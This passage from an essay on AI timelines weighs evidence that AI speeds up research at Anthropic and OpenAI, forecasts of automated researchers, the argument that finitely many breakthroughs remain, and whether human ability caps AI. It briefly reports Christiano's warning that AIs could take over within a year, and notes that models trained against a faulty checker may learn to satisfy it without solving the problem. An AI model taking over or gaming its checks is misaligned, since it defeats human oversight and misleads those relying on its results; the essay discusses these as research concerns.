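Anthropic's figures on who does its research also suggest a speed-up of less than tenfold. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The measure weights tasks by how long they would take a human, and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. If Claude had finished its 26% instantly and given no help with the rest, the staff would have worked only 1.35 times as fast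 (1/0.74). The true figure is surely higher, because AI also helps with the work that people lead and runs experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for. But that extra help would have to be enormous to produce a tenfold speed-up. A smaller but noticeable speed-up is more plausible.

### Success rates at OpenAI

OpenAI has measured how often its agents finish the jobs that researchers give them. It published the first results in September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), and a second report under the same main title in November. The Rundown AI gives the November figures by length of task, and Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) gives two of the figures by type of work.

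| Work given to the agents | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Checking on training runs | – | 79% |
| Writing code for inference (running trained models) | – | 25% |

The success rate on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months. Some of the gain may have come from the researchers, who changed the mix of tasks and may have learned which ones to hand over. In the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. That method cannot measure success on work whose value only becomes clear months later, such as choosing a research direction.

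OpenAI's staff also found the agents weakest at choosing research directions. In interviews they criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. One researcher had "no confidence" of staying better than AI at coming up with ideas. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team in exchange for three months with the best agents.

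OpenAI warned that the overall pace of research would probably not keep up with measures like these, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' time. If AI did four fifths of a project instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would go five times as fast, and further improvement on the automated part would make no difference. OpenAI's success rates for checking training runs and writing inference code differ enough to make this a real constraint for now. Optimists answer that the hard tasks are getting easier for AI too, and the figures for longer tasks support them.

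### From a speed-up to a date

On 10 November the AI Futures Project used METR's findings to make a forecast. Lifland and colleagues first estimated that AI caused roughly 80% of the increase in pace from 1 to 1.9 times the historical rate, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times that rate. They then used several methods to forecast that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 and that TED-AI had a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

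One of these methods extrapolates the speed-up that staff report. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had explained a version of it for an easier milestone, the Automated Coder. That is an AI good enough that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. With Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates, the calculation goes as follows:

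1. AI makes the company's programmers twice as fast today. The gain over working without AI is therefore 2 − 1 = 1.
2. The gain doubles every five months.
3. An Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20, or a gain of 19.
4. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

Changing the inputs shows which of them matter most:

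| Speed-up in August 2026 | Doubling time of the gain | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 4 | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 10 months | Early 2030 |

Starting from 1.2, the top of the range in METR's experiment, delays the result by only a year. Doubling the doubling time delays it by almost two years. Constant exaggeration in self-reports therefore has a fairly small effect on the date. If employees always report three times the true gain, the reported gain still doubles when the true one does. But if the exaggeration grows with each new model, the reported gain will double faster than the true one, and the forecast date will be too early.

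The doubling time is also the input with the least evidence behind it. Anthropic's surveys put the speed-up in coding at 1.25 times and, seven months later, at 4 times, which would mean that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubled every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to about 3.5 months because one model, Mythos Preview, was above the company's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. The extrapolation then continues for more than four doublings, although the surveys cover fewer than four. It may also be too cautious, since a constant doubling time leaves out the possibility that automation makes the gain grow faster.

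When Lifland and colleagues used self-reports to forecast SAR in November, they got mid-2028, the latest date from any of their simple methods. A linear extrapolation of AI's "research taste", meaning its skill at choosing what to try, gave the second half of 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads gave late 2027. Most of these results depend on data from the same company over much the same months, so they don't independently confirm one another.

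The earliest date, February 2027, came from the group's full model. Lifland and colleagues ran it as before and kept only the simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. In August, even Kokotajlo's version had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large. A model that gave the outcome such low odds may have the wrong structure, and discarding the runs that don't match cannot fix that. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the mismatch but reached no strong conclusion. They found that the date moved later when they also required the simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May. The 2027 forecast is a reasonable reading of a very fast year, but the low odds the model had given such a year are a reason for wide error bars in both directions.

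### Christiano and Mowshowitz

Paul Christiano helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano said on Patel's podcast that AI was on course for very rapid progress very soon, and that AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. He called for a pause until AI companies are much better at security and at making their systems behave as intended.

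This warning about what could happen differs from a forecast of the median year for human-level AI. An AI might be able to seize control while doing many human jobs badly, and a person can call for a pause over a risk well below 50%. But someone who thinks a takeover is possible within a year must also think AI could soon be extremely capable at the tasks a takeover requires.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, is more moderate about dates and puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 not far below 50%. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028. He is cautious because past measurements are noisy and small differences in the rate of acceleration change the date a lot. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

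Mowshowitz was also unimpressed by the alarm over METR's assessment, because the companies had been reporting much the same thing for months. His point is fair, but outside confirmation was still useful, since the companies' reports relied heavily on their own staff and METR had seen the underlying data.

OpenAI's published goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That is later than the AI Futures Project's forecast, and less demanding because the researcher would work under human supervision. The company thinks it has already reached its previous goal, an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction.

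### From AI research to most human tasks

Even if SAR arrives in 2027, TED-AI would have to follow within months to arrive before 2028. If SAR came in July, for example, automated researchers would have less than six months to produce an AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Mowshowitz expects this step to be quick, because a company could put its automated researchers to work on whatever abilities its models still lack.

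Other office jobs may be harder to automate than AI research. A training experiment produces a score within days, while a company may need a year to find out whether it hired the right manager or entered the right market. METR was uncertain how far its findings carry over to broader real-world ability. In April, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) cited findings that AI was still failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects, though the failure rate is probably lower now that newer models have appeared. At about the same time, Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them four times as fast at coding. AI can evidently transform the work of the people who build it while doing poorly at much other work on a computer.

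Physical work adds more delay. Automated researchers might find ways for robots to learn from fewer examples, which would remove one of the main obstacles to better robot hands. But somebody would still have to build the robots and let them practise on real objects, and faster software research does not change the speed of either. HLMI, which requires machines to do every task, could therefore come years after TED-AI even if the AI Futures Project is right about 2027.

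## How many breakthroughs remain, and whether a finite number is enough

Most people who expect human-level AI soon can still name something important that AI does badly, such as learning from a few examples. One popular argument is that it hardly matters what AI lacks, because the gap must come down to a finite number of ideas, and researchers will eventually find them all if they keep having ideas.

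### The argument

In full, the argument goes like this:

1. Human intelligence exists.
2. A finite specification, chiefly the human genome, was enough to build it.
3. So a finite number of ideas is enough to build human-level AI. Researchers already have some of them and lack the other N.
4. Researchers will go on discovering ideas of this kind.
5. So they will discover all N, and human-level AI will follow.

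A breakthrough here means an idea that no amount of extra money, data or computing power would replace.

The first three steps are plausible but establish very little, because anything that can be built has a finite description. If a drug that cures every cancer is possible, it too is a finite number of ideas away, but that isn't a reason to expect it by 2100. Human-level AI has the advantage that a working example of intelligence already exists. This is good evidence that a physical system can be intelligent, but it doesn't show that N is small.

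The fourth step is also weaker than it looks. Researchers could have ideas for centuries without having the right ones, or could find the right ones only once every thousand years. Even if the number of breakthroughs needed is finite, predicting a date requires knowing roughly how many remain and how fast researchers are making them.

### The size of the genome

The genome looks like a way to put an upper bound on N. It has about 3.1 billion letters of four kinds, which at two bits per letter comes to about 775 megabytes. OpenAI's GPT-3 language model, released in 2020, has 175 billion adjustable numbers, which take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, or about 450 times as much. The genome is too small to list the brain's connections, let alone what an adult knows, so it must be more like a set of instructions for growing a brain that learns.

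Engineers therefore probably don't have to discover billions of separate facts about thinking. But the genome's 775 megabytes could still describe hundreds of complicated ideas, or one simple idea surrounded by a lot of biological detail, since a long novel takes up about one megabyte. Human intelligence also depends on more than the genome, which works only inside a living cell and produces a brain that needs years of experience and other people to learn from.

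A short specification can also be very hard to find. A 256-bit encryption key fits into 32 bytes, but no computer could find one by trying every possibility, even in the lifetime of the universe. AI researchers have much better methods than trying everything, but we would need to know how much better, and we can't infer that from the length of the genome.

People who reason from the human brain can thus reach opposite conclusions about N. *Foom & Doom 1*, an essay on how AI might develop, argues that there is a single undiscovered "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and takes the brain as proof that it exists. Tsvi argues in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with another AI safety researcher, that a very strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas. On this view, evolution found those ideas through an enormous search, with constant feedback about which designs worked,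 and people have found only a few, none very impressive.

### How long N breakthroughs would take

A simple model shows how much depends on the two unknowns. Suppose that breakthroughs arrive one after another at an average rate of *r* a year, and that the chance of one next year is the same however long ago the last one came. The average wait for all N is then N/*r* years. The chance that all of them arrive within *t* years is

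1 − e^(−*rt*) × [1 + *rt* + (*rt*)²/2! + … + (*rt*)^(N−1)/(N−1)!]

where the part after the minus sign is the chance that fewer than N have arrived. With five breakthroughs to go, at one per decade, *rt* is 10 after a century. The bracket adds up to about 644, and e^(−10) is about 0.000045, so the chance of still waiting is about 3%.

| Breakthroughs remaining, at one per decade | Average wait | Within 10 years | Within 100 years | Within 300 years |
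|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 2 | 20 years | 26% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 5 | 50 years | 0.4% | 97% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 | 100 years | Almost 0% | 54% | Over 99.9% |
| 20 | 200 years | Almost 0% | 0.3% | 98% |
| 50 | 500 years | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 0.05% |

Someone who thinks five breakthroughs remain and someone who thinks 20 remain will disagree sharply about whether human-level AI will arrive this century, but both should expect it within 300 years. The finite-list argument is therefore strongest over a few centuries, where it holds even if N is very uncertain, provided that N is in the tens at most and the rate of breakthroughs doesn't fall. The rate matters just as much as the number. Twenty breakthroughs would have a 53% chance of arriving within a century if one came every five years on average, which is close to the 56% chance for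 five breakthroughs if one came every 20 years.

Breakthroughs have no standard unit, so a forecast can depend on how finely the forecaster divides them. Suppose one forecaster counts five big breakthroughs and expects one per decade, while another divides each into ten smaller steps and expects one step a year. Both get an average wait of 50 years, but the first forecaster's chance of seeing them all within 30 years is 18%, and the second's is 0.05%. The second forecast looks far more certain although it contains no new information. Delays average out over many small steps only if they are independent, and steps towards the same big idea are likely to be delayed together.

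The model also assumes that problems are solved one at a time. If a separate team worked on each problem from the start, and each problem took ten years on average, the average wait for all five would be 10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5), or 23 years instead of 50. For 20 problems it would be 36 years instead of 200. Real research is somewhere in between, because several groups are pursuing different missing abilities at once, but some problems only become workable after others are solved.

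### What researchers think is missing

The computer scientist Stuart Russell named four missing abilities in *Human Compatible* (2019):

- Using language and common sense, well enough to learn from books.
- Learning concepts and theories that build on one another, as scientists do.
- Discovering high-level actions, such as "fly to London", so that a planner can think about next month without considering every movement of a finger.
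- Managing its own thinking, by choosing which lines of thought to pursue.

AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* collected longer lists from other critics around 2019. The psychologist Gary Marcus thought that deep learning (training networks with many layers) needed too much data, could not handle the nested structure of language, and transferred little of what it learned from one task to another. Several researchers doubted that such networks could build rich models of cause and effect.

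Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that AI probably still needed "one or two more big breakthroughs". He was thinking of continual learning (learning on the job after training has ended), better memory, more efficient use of the text a model takes in at once, and better long-term planning. He named four problems but expected only one or two breakthroughs, so he presumably thinks one idea could solve several of them.

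Yann LeCun, the most prominent critic of language models, said before leaving Meta in 2025 that scaling them up would not be enough for human-level AI. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, his new company, AMI Labs, is working on world models, systems that learn how the world behaves by observing it. While a language model predicts the next word, LeCun's design compresses what it observes into an abstract summary and predicts how the summary will change. A second system would act, learn from the results and use the world model to test plans before carrying them out.

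It is still unsettled whether language models already contain world models. *Transformer* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it the board, and found that its internal activity represented the board. A later model predicted driving directions in New York almost perfectly, but its internal map of the city was full of impossible routes.

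| Missing ability | Who listed it | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Language and common sense | Russell, Marcus | Largely achieved in text, with lapses of taste and judgment |
| Carrying lessons over to new tasks | Marcus | Partly achieved, as with the games for Mollick's undocumented keyboard |
| Planning in high-level steps | Russell, LeCun, Hassabis | Achieved for software tasks that take people hours, but unproven over months |
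| Managing its own thinking | Russell | Largely achieved for problems with checkable answers |
| Building new concepts and theories | Russell, Hassabis | Major results in mathematics, but no theory on the scale of relativity |
| Learning from little data | Marcus | Not achieved in the leading models |
| Continual learning | Hassabis | Not achieved in the leading models, whose weights stay fixed after training |
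| World models | LeCun, Hassabis | Early versions, much less developed than language models |

AI has made most progress on the older items. This supports the view that the list is finite, but it may be partly because critics replace solved items with unsolved ones. Carlini (2025), a computer scientist who was about to join Anthropic, describes this happening to him in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*. In 2021 he had been fairly sure that a program trained to predict the next word could not stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs. When that turned out to be wrong, he looked for a better limit and could not find one he trusted. The last barrier he could think of was producing new knowledge, which AI did when it refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026.

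Carlini recommends that anyone who believes in a fundamental limit write it down in advance, along with a promise to admit the mistake if AI crosses it. He also says that comparing AI progress to building taller towers to reach the Moon is weak, because physical laws explain why no tower will get there, but nobody has found a law that stops language models at some level. He still expected that something would eventually get in the way, because scaling anything up by many powers of ten usually causes unforeseen problems.

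Learning from little data is the item on which AI has made the least progress. The *Transformer* article compares its writer, who passed a driving test after about 50 hours of supervised practice, with Waymo's software, which has driven more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation. The comparison is somewhat unfair because a teenager starts driving lessons with a decade and a half of experience of moving objects, roads and other people, but nobody thinks this explains the whole gap. In the debate between Tsvi and Abram, Abram answered that researchers had already trained language models to about the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019, on roughly as much text as a child encounters. They did it by adjusting the network's design and going over the text more times. This suggests that models use so much data partly because so much is available, though GPT-2 was far from human level.

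### From "one or two" to none

AGI may require no further breakthroughs. Paul Christiano raised this possibility in 2017, writing in a passage quoted by AI Impacts that researchers might build AGI without any "qualitatively new ideas" about how intelligence works. Hassabis has moved towards this view during 2026 without adopting it. In January he leaned towards needing one or two new ideas. In a later interview quoted by Transformer, he put the chance that new ideas are needed at roughly 50% and said that existing techniques might otherwise be enough "with some innovation".

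Hassabis also changed his forecast of when AGI would arrive. In January he thought it was five to ten years away, by a demanding definition that includes physical skill and the creativity of an Einstein or a Mozart. In June he told an audience at Stanford that it would come around 2030, give or take a year, and that "we can see what extra things are needed", according to McDowell (2026). By October he expected it in two to three years. Hunt (2026), in *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*, notes that he did not say which technical advance had changed his mind. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) says DeepMind still has several technical limits to overcome.

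Expecting AGI within three years is consistent with thinking that big ideas could be missing. At one breakthrough per decade, the chance of getting a single missing idea within three years is 26%, and the chance of getting two is 4%. Suppose there is a 50% chance that nothing is missing, a 25% chance that one idea is, and a 25% chance that two are, and that AGI would arrive within three years if nothing was missing. The total chance is then 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.26 + 0.25 × 0.04, or about 57%, and 50 of those 57 percentage points come from the case in which present methods are enough. Someone certain that two ideas were missing would need to expect one about every 21 months to give AGI an even chance within three years.

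Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks the field has to go back to looking for ideas. He described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, and what follows as "the age of research again, just with big computers". That view is consistent with one remaining idea or 30, so it isn't an estimate of how many breakthroughs remain.

The same goes for a survey published in 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. A respondent who thought that one modest idea was missing and would be found within two years should have given the same answer as one who expected to wait two centuries. The result therefore doesn't show how far away AGI is, although people often cite it as evidence that AGI is distant. The meaning of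 "current approaches" has also changed. Developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning with checkable answers, in which a model is trained on problems such as coding or mathematics and a program checks its answers. One could describe this as more scaling or as the discovery of one of the missing ideas.

Some of the supposedly missing ideas may also be unnecessary. Yuan Cao, who left DeepMind to found Unreasonable Labs, believes language models cannot invent truly new concepts by themselves and must be combined with explicit symbolic reasoning. His company's system designed a strong, light and flexible sheet with overlapping scales like those of a butterfly's wing. When Transformer gave the same problem to an ordinary language model, Claude Opus 4.8, it produced a similar design that looked passable to two non-experts. Engineers had been publishing designs inspired by butterfly wings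 for decades, so the problem may not have required a new concept.

Adam Marblestone, who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, suggests that people may be good at learning what matters in human life, such as recognising faces, and that an AI can predict how proteins fold without that ability. A list of everything brains do that AI does not therefore probably overstates N, at least for milestones that leave out physical and social work. HLMI covers every task, so far fewer items on the list could be skipped.

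### How fast the ideas have come

Russell was wary of predicting when breakthroughs would happen, and his favourite example is from nuclear physics. In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on the atom, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from it as "moonshine". The next day, Leo Szilard read about the speech and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. We can't estimate the average rate of breakthroughs from one case, but this one shows that even the leading expert may have little warning.

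The Median Group, a small research organisation, tried to use history to estimate how quickly AI insights arrive and how many remain. Its insight-based timelines model derives the rate of discovery from a list of past insights and the year of each. It derives the amount remaining from an estimate of how much of the necessary insight researchers already have. It then projects the past rate forward to produce a range of dates.

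Using dated discoveries improves on guessing, but they are much better evidence about the rate of discovery than about N. Suppose a list contains 60 insights from the past 60 years, or one a year. If these are 90% of the total, about seven remain, and human-level AI is about seven years away at that rate. If they are half, it is 60 years away, and if they are 10%, it is 540 years away. The list doesn't show which fraction is right. Hanson's percentages had the same weakness, although he asked about progress in general and the Median Group tried to break it into pieces.

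Even the rate depends on what one counts. The blogger Scott Alexander lists six landmarks on the way to modern language models in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026):

- neural networks in the 1950s
- networks with several layers in 1967
- modern deep learning in 2010
- the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017
- training on human feedback in 2022
- step-by-step reasoning in 2024

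Landmarks have come about once every 12 years overall, but once every four years since 2010. If two more are needed, finding both would take an average of 24 years at the first rate and eight at the second. But the recent landmarks could be smaller ones that people drawing up the list in 2060 would leave out.

Alexander uses a different method to answer people who think that AI is far away because it needs a new paradigm. He applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it can be expected to continue. If the last advance of a certain size happened T years ago, the chance of having to wait more than *x* further years for the next one is T/(T + *x*). This gives a 50% chance of an equally big advance within T years and a 25% chance within T/3 years. The transformer appeared nine years ago, so an advance as big has a 50% chance of arriving within nine years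 and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as big as deep learning, which happened 16 years ago, the chances are 50% within 16 years and 25% within about five.

Alexander therefore argues that even people who think language models are a dead end should give a 25% chance to finding the replacement in the next three to five years, about when believers in language models expect AGI. His conclusion is hard to avoid for anyone whose only objection is that AGI needs a new paradigm. But the same formula gives a 10% chance that the next advance as big as the transformer will take more than 81 years, and a 10% chance that one as big as deep learning will take more than 144 years. It also estimates only the time to the next big advance, which may not lead towards human-level AI. If only one new paradigm in three did, the wait would be much longer.

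Alexander responds to the objection that later ideas are harder to find by arguing that fields also attract more researchers, which tends to keep the time between advances roughly constant. He adds that AI research has grown unusually fast and will soon have help from AI itself. Whether discovery will slow over the coming decades anyway remains an open question. Money is not the obstacle for at least the next few years. LeCun's company and Ineffable Intelligence, founded by David Silver, each raised more than $1 billion. Silver hopes to produce superintelligence from trial and error without any human examples.

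### Problems that reveal themselves gradually

Any list of the abilities AI still lacks contains only the ones people have noticed. *The AI Progress Paradox*, a blog post from around 2023, argues that people discover the full size of some problems only as they solve them. Engineers working on driverless cars had to keep a car in its lane before they could learn about windblown rubbish, and had to deal with rubbish before their cars drove far enough to meet fire engines. Nobody foresaw that protesters would disable the cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, or that one would drive into wet concrete. Cancer research has followed the same pattern for more than fifty years. Drugs that worked for one patient failed for another, and researchers realised that cancer was many diseases.

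AI researchers have often solved a problem and found that it was only part of the task. People once assumed that a machine would have to think to play good chess. Then programmers built good chess programs that did nothing else, and learned that chess was a poor test of thinking. On this account, critics of AI can be honest when they raise their standards after such a success, although they are often accused of moving the goalposts.

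Suppose we extend the waiting-time model so that each breakthrough reveals, on average, *m* further ones that nobody had noticed. If *m* is below 1, a list of N breakthroughs grows to N/(1 − *m*) by the time researchers finish.

| New problems revealed per breakthrough | Total, starting from a list of five | Average wait at one per decade |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 50 years |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 years |
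| 0.8 | 25 | 250 years |
| 0.9 | 50 | 500 years |

If *m* stayed at 1 or above, the average total would be infinite. But human intelligence is finite, and the abilities of a human brain existed before anyone tried to copy them, so the surprises have to run out as long as the definition of human level stays fixed. The known part of N grows while N itself stays the same. The objection is therefore a reason to multiply Hassabis's "one or two" by some factor, but not to think that the work will never end.

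Events since 2023 support the objection less well than its examples did at the time. Waymo's cars still make strange mistakes, such as driving in circles, but they now carry passengers on ordinary city streets. The list of driving problems was very long, but most of it has turned out to be solvable. *The AI Progress Paradox* also described the successes of language models as many versions of one achievement. It argued that the models could do tasks a new employee could finish in a few minutes, without background knowledge or second thoughts, and that expecting them to complete large, open-ended projects was no more reasonable than expecting a tennis champion to win the Tour de France. Within about three years, AI agents were completing programming tasks that take people several hours and involve a lot of revision. The post's doubts about long-term memory have held up better, since memory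 is still on Hassabis's list.

One version of the objection, from the debate between Tsvi and Abram, compares AI research to whack-a-mole. An optimist can suggest a fix for each shortcoming that a sceptic names, but after enough rounds the optimist should expect shortcomings that nobody has named. Abram replied that researchers can try again as often as they like when a fix fails, so they don't need a complete theory of intelligence before they start. He added that they don't need to fix every shortcoming themselves, because AI that is good enough at research could take over the work.

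Retrying makes eventual success more likely but doesn't limit how long it takes. Faster discovery could change the dates a great deal. If the rate of discovery started at one breakthrough per decade and doubled every ten years, the expected number would reach 20 after about 39 years, compared with 200 years at a constant rate. METR's findings at Anthropic are some evidence that AI is already speeding up research, but writing experiments faster is different from having a new idea. Both participants in the debate agreed at the time that language models did badly on truly novel problems. AI's results in mathematics since then are strong evidence that this weakness was temporary in mathematics, where a machine can check each attempt. They are weaker evidence about fields where a wrong idea can look promising for years.

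Alexander adds that needing a new paradigm might hardly delay progress. As long as scaling language models works, companies have little reason to take a risk on anything else. If it stops working, they will try every existing alternative. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but he thinks most of that time was spent building bigger models, and the computers for that now exist. Progress could then resume from wherever language models had stopped.

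This is plausible for an idea that runs on the same chips and learns from the same data. World models may be a harder case. Oliver Cameron, whose company Odyssey builds them, told Transformer that today's general-purpose ones are roughly where language models were with GPT-2 and need far more data to improve. Language models could learn from text already on the internet, but world models would ideally learn from first-person video of everyday tasks, which is much scarcer. Some startups therefore pay people to wear head-mounted cameras while they cook or wash clothes.

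## Whether human achievement is a ceiling

If researchers found every idea on their lists, AI would have the abilities that people have. Some critics think progress would then stop, or would stop a little earlier, because human ability is some kind of limit. They could mean any of three claims:

- No system can be much more capable than people.
- Such a system is possible, but people cannot build it.
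- People can build it, but not by training it on human work, because a learner cannot exceed its teachers.

None of these rules out a machine that matches an average worker. But HLMI requires machines to do every task better than human workers, and TED-AI requires them to beat top experts. If the claim about training is right, lower milestones are in doubt too, because a student who can at best equal the teacher will usually end up worse than the teacher.

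### Extendible methods

After arguing that human-level AI will come, Chalmers argued that AI+, which is AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, would follow within decades:

1. If people build human-level AI, they will do it by an extendible method, meaning one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems.
2. Soon afterwards, they will be able to extend the method.
3. Extending it will produce AI+.
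4. So, absent defeaters, AI+ will arrive soon after human-level AI.

The second and third steps follow from the definition, so the argument depends on the first. Some methods of producing intelligence are not extendible. Parents produce human-level intelligence, but Chalmers noted that having better sex would not make their babies more intelligent. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because once a copy behaves like the original, making it more accurate adds no intelligence. Machine learning looks more promising, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

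Developers have now extended machine learning many times, which is better evidence for the first step than anyone had in 2010. But this evidence comes from systems that were mostly below human level. A method can improve easily for years and then stop, and calling it extendible does not show where it will stop.

Chalmers considered the possibility that people are at a "limit point". We might be as intelligent as any system can be, or we might be at a local peak, where any small change would make us less intelligent although very different systems could be more intelligent. He answered that it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to an upper limit. A local peak is also less likely when a mind can vary in an enormous number of ways, because at least one of them will probably be an improvement. Even if we are at a local peak, designers can jump to a very different design,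 which evolution cannot do.

The first answer is stronger because people built civilisations almost as soon, in evolutionary terms, as they were clever enough to do so. Chalmers reported in his 2012 reply that the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who doubted that AI far above human level was possible, still thought it would be surprising if the least intelligence needed for civilisation were also the most that is possible.

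McDermott also objected that no method can be extended without limit, but Chalmers replied that AI+ needs only a small extension. Selmer Bringsjord argued that computers belong to a limited class of computing systems and can never create anything outside it. But mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all belong to that class, so it could easily include something cleverer than Einstein.

The remaining claim is that a better mind is possible but people cannot build one. It would be a strange coincidence if people could build a mind as capable as their own but no better, and Chalmers saw little reason to expect it. People might fail to reach even human level, but the obstacle would then be one of the missing breakthroughs, not a ceiling at human achievement.

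### Brains and computers

The human brain evolved under limits that have nothing to do with how intelligent a system can be. Commenters on the forum post *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* mentioned several of them, including the need for a baby's head to fit through the birth canal.

| | Human brain | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of signals | A neuron fires about 1 to 100 times a second | A processor runs through billions of cycles a second |
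| Speed of signals | Up to about 120 metres a second along a nerve | About 200 million metres a second in optical cable |
| Power | 12 to 20 watts | About 1,000 watts for a single leading AI chip |
| Size | About 1.3 litres | Whole buildings |
| Copying | Nobody can copy an adult's knowledge, and training a new expert takes decades | Minutes |

GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes, so a connection of 10 gigabits a second can copy it in under five minutes.

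The brain makes up for much of its slowness by having about 86 billion neurons work at the same time, so these figures do not mean that a computer is millions of times more intelligent than a person. The brain also uses far less energy than the computers that run leading AI models, which suggests that computers could do far more with the energy they use.

Speed and numbers might be enough for AI to surpass people even if the brain's methods were close to the best possible. For example, a thousand copies of a good mathematician, each working ten times as fast as the original, could do 10,000 years of mathematics in one year, since the work doesn't depend on factories. Chalmers imagined a more extreme case, a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. His example is less realistic and misleading, because the project spent most of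 its money on plants to produce uranium and plutonium, and faster thinking would not have made the plants run much faster.

### How a learner can pass its teachers

A language model starts by learning to predict text that people wrote, but this does not necessarily limit it to imitating them. A learner can surpass its teachers in several ways, and chess provides the clearest examples.

Averaging is the simplest way for a model to outperform the people it learns from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on records of online chess games. In one version, every player in the training data had a rating of 1000 or less, which is beginner level. The model learned only to predict their moves, yet it played at a rating of about 1500.

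The difference came from how the researchers used the model's predictions. The model gives each possible move a probability. If it picks moves in proportion to those probabilities, it plays like a typical beginner, mistakes included. Always picking the most likely move is like taking a vote among thousands of beginners, whose mistakes tend to cancel out.

Suppose that in 80% of positions, 40% of players find the best move and the rest make various less common mistakes. In the other 20% of positions, 30% of players find the best move and 70% make the same mistake. A typical player finds the best move 38% of the time (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.3). A vote among the players finds it 80% of the time, because the best move is the most common choice in every position of the first kind, but the vote is wrong in every position of the second kind. Averaging removes the mistakes that people make separately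 and keeps the ones they share, which limits how much it can improve on individual players. Zhang and colleagues found that a model trained on players rated up to 1500 did no better than those players, which the researchers attributed to too little variety in the data.

A learner needs information from a source other than people's choices to correct mistakes that everyone makes. One such source is search, which lets a chess program look several moves ahead and detect that a popular move loses the queen.

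AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Science* in 2018, combined search with self-play. It knew the rules of chess but never saw a human game. It learned by repeating a cycle:

1. A neural network looks at a position, suggests promising moves and estimates who will win.
2. A search follows up these suggestions and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice.
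3. The program plays whole games against itself in this way, and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its suggestions are closer to the moves the search chose and its estimates are closer to the results.

The next search starts from better suggestions and finds even better moves. AlphaZero began by playing at random. After four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, it had overtaken Stockfish, a program already far stronger than any person. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

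Reinforcement learning with checkable answers applies the same idea to problems that have no opponent. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in one attempt out of 1,000, and a program can check each attempt. The chance of at least one success after *n* attempts is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 63% after 1,000 attempts and more than 99% after 5,000. Training on the successes makes further successes more likely. No person needs to know how to prove the theorem, as long as the program can check a proof of it.

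Training with a checker can fail if the model never succeeds, because it then has nothing to learn from. It can also fail if the checker is faulty, because the model may learn to satisfy the checker without solving the problem. Human writing helps with the first difficulty, because a model that has read a lot of mathematics makes much better attempts than one that starts at random. For tasks like this, human work gives the model a starting point but does not limit how far it can improve.

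### The Riemann hypothesis

AlphaZero succeeded at a game. In 2026, AI produced mathematical results that no person had achieved, though the amount of human help varied greatly between them.

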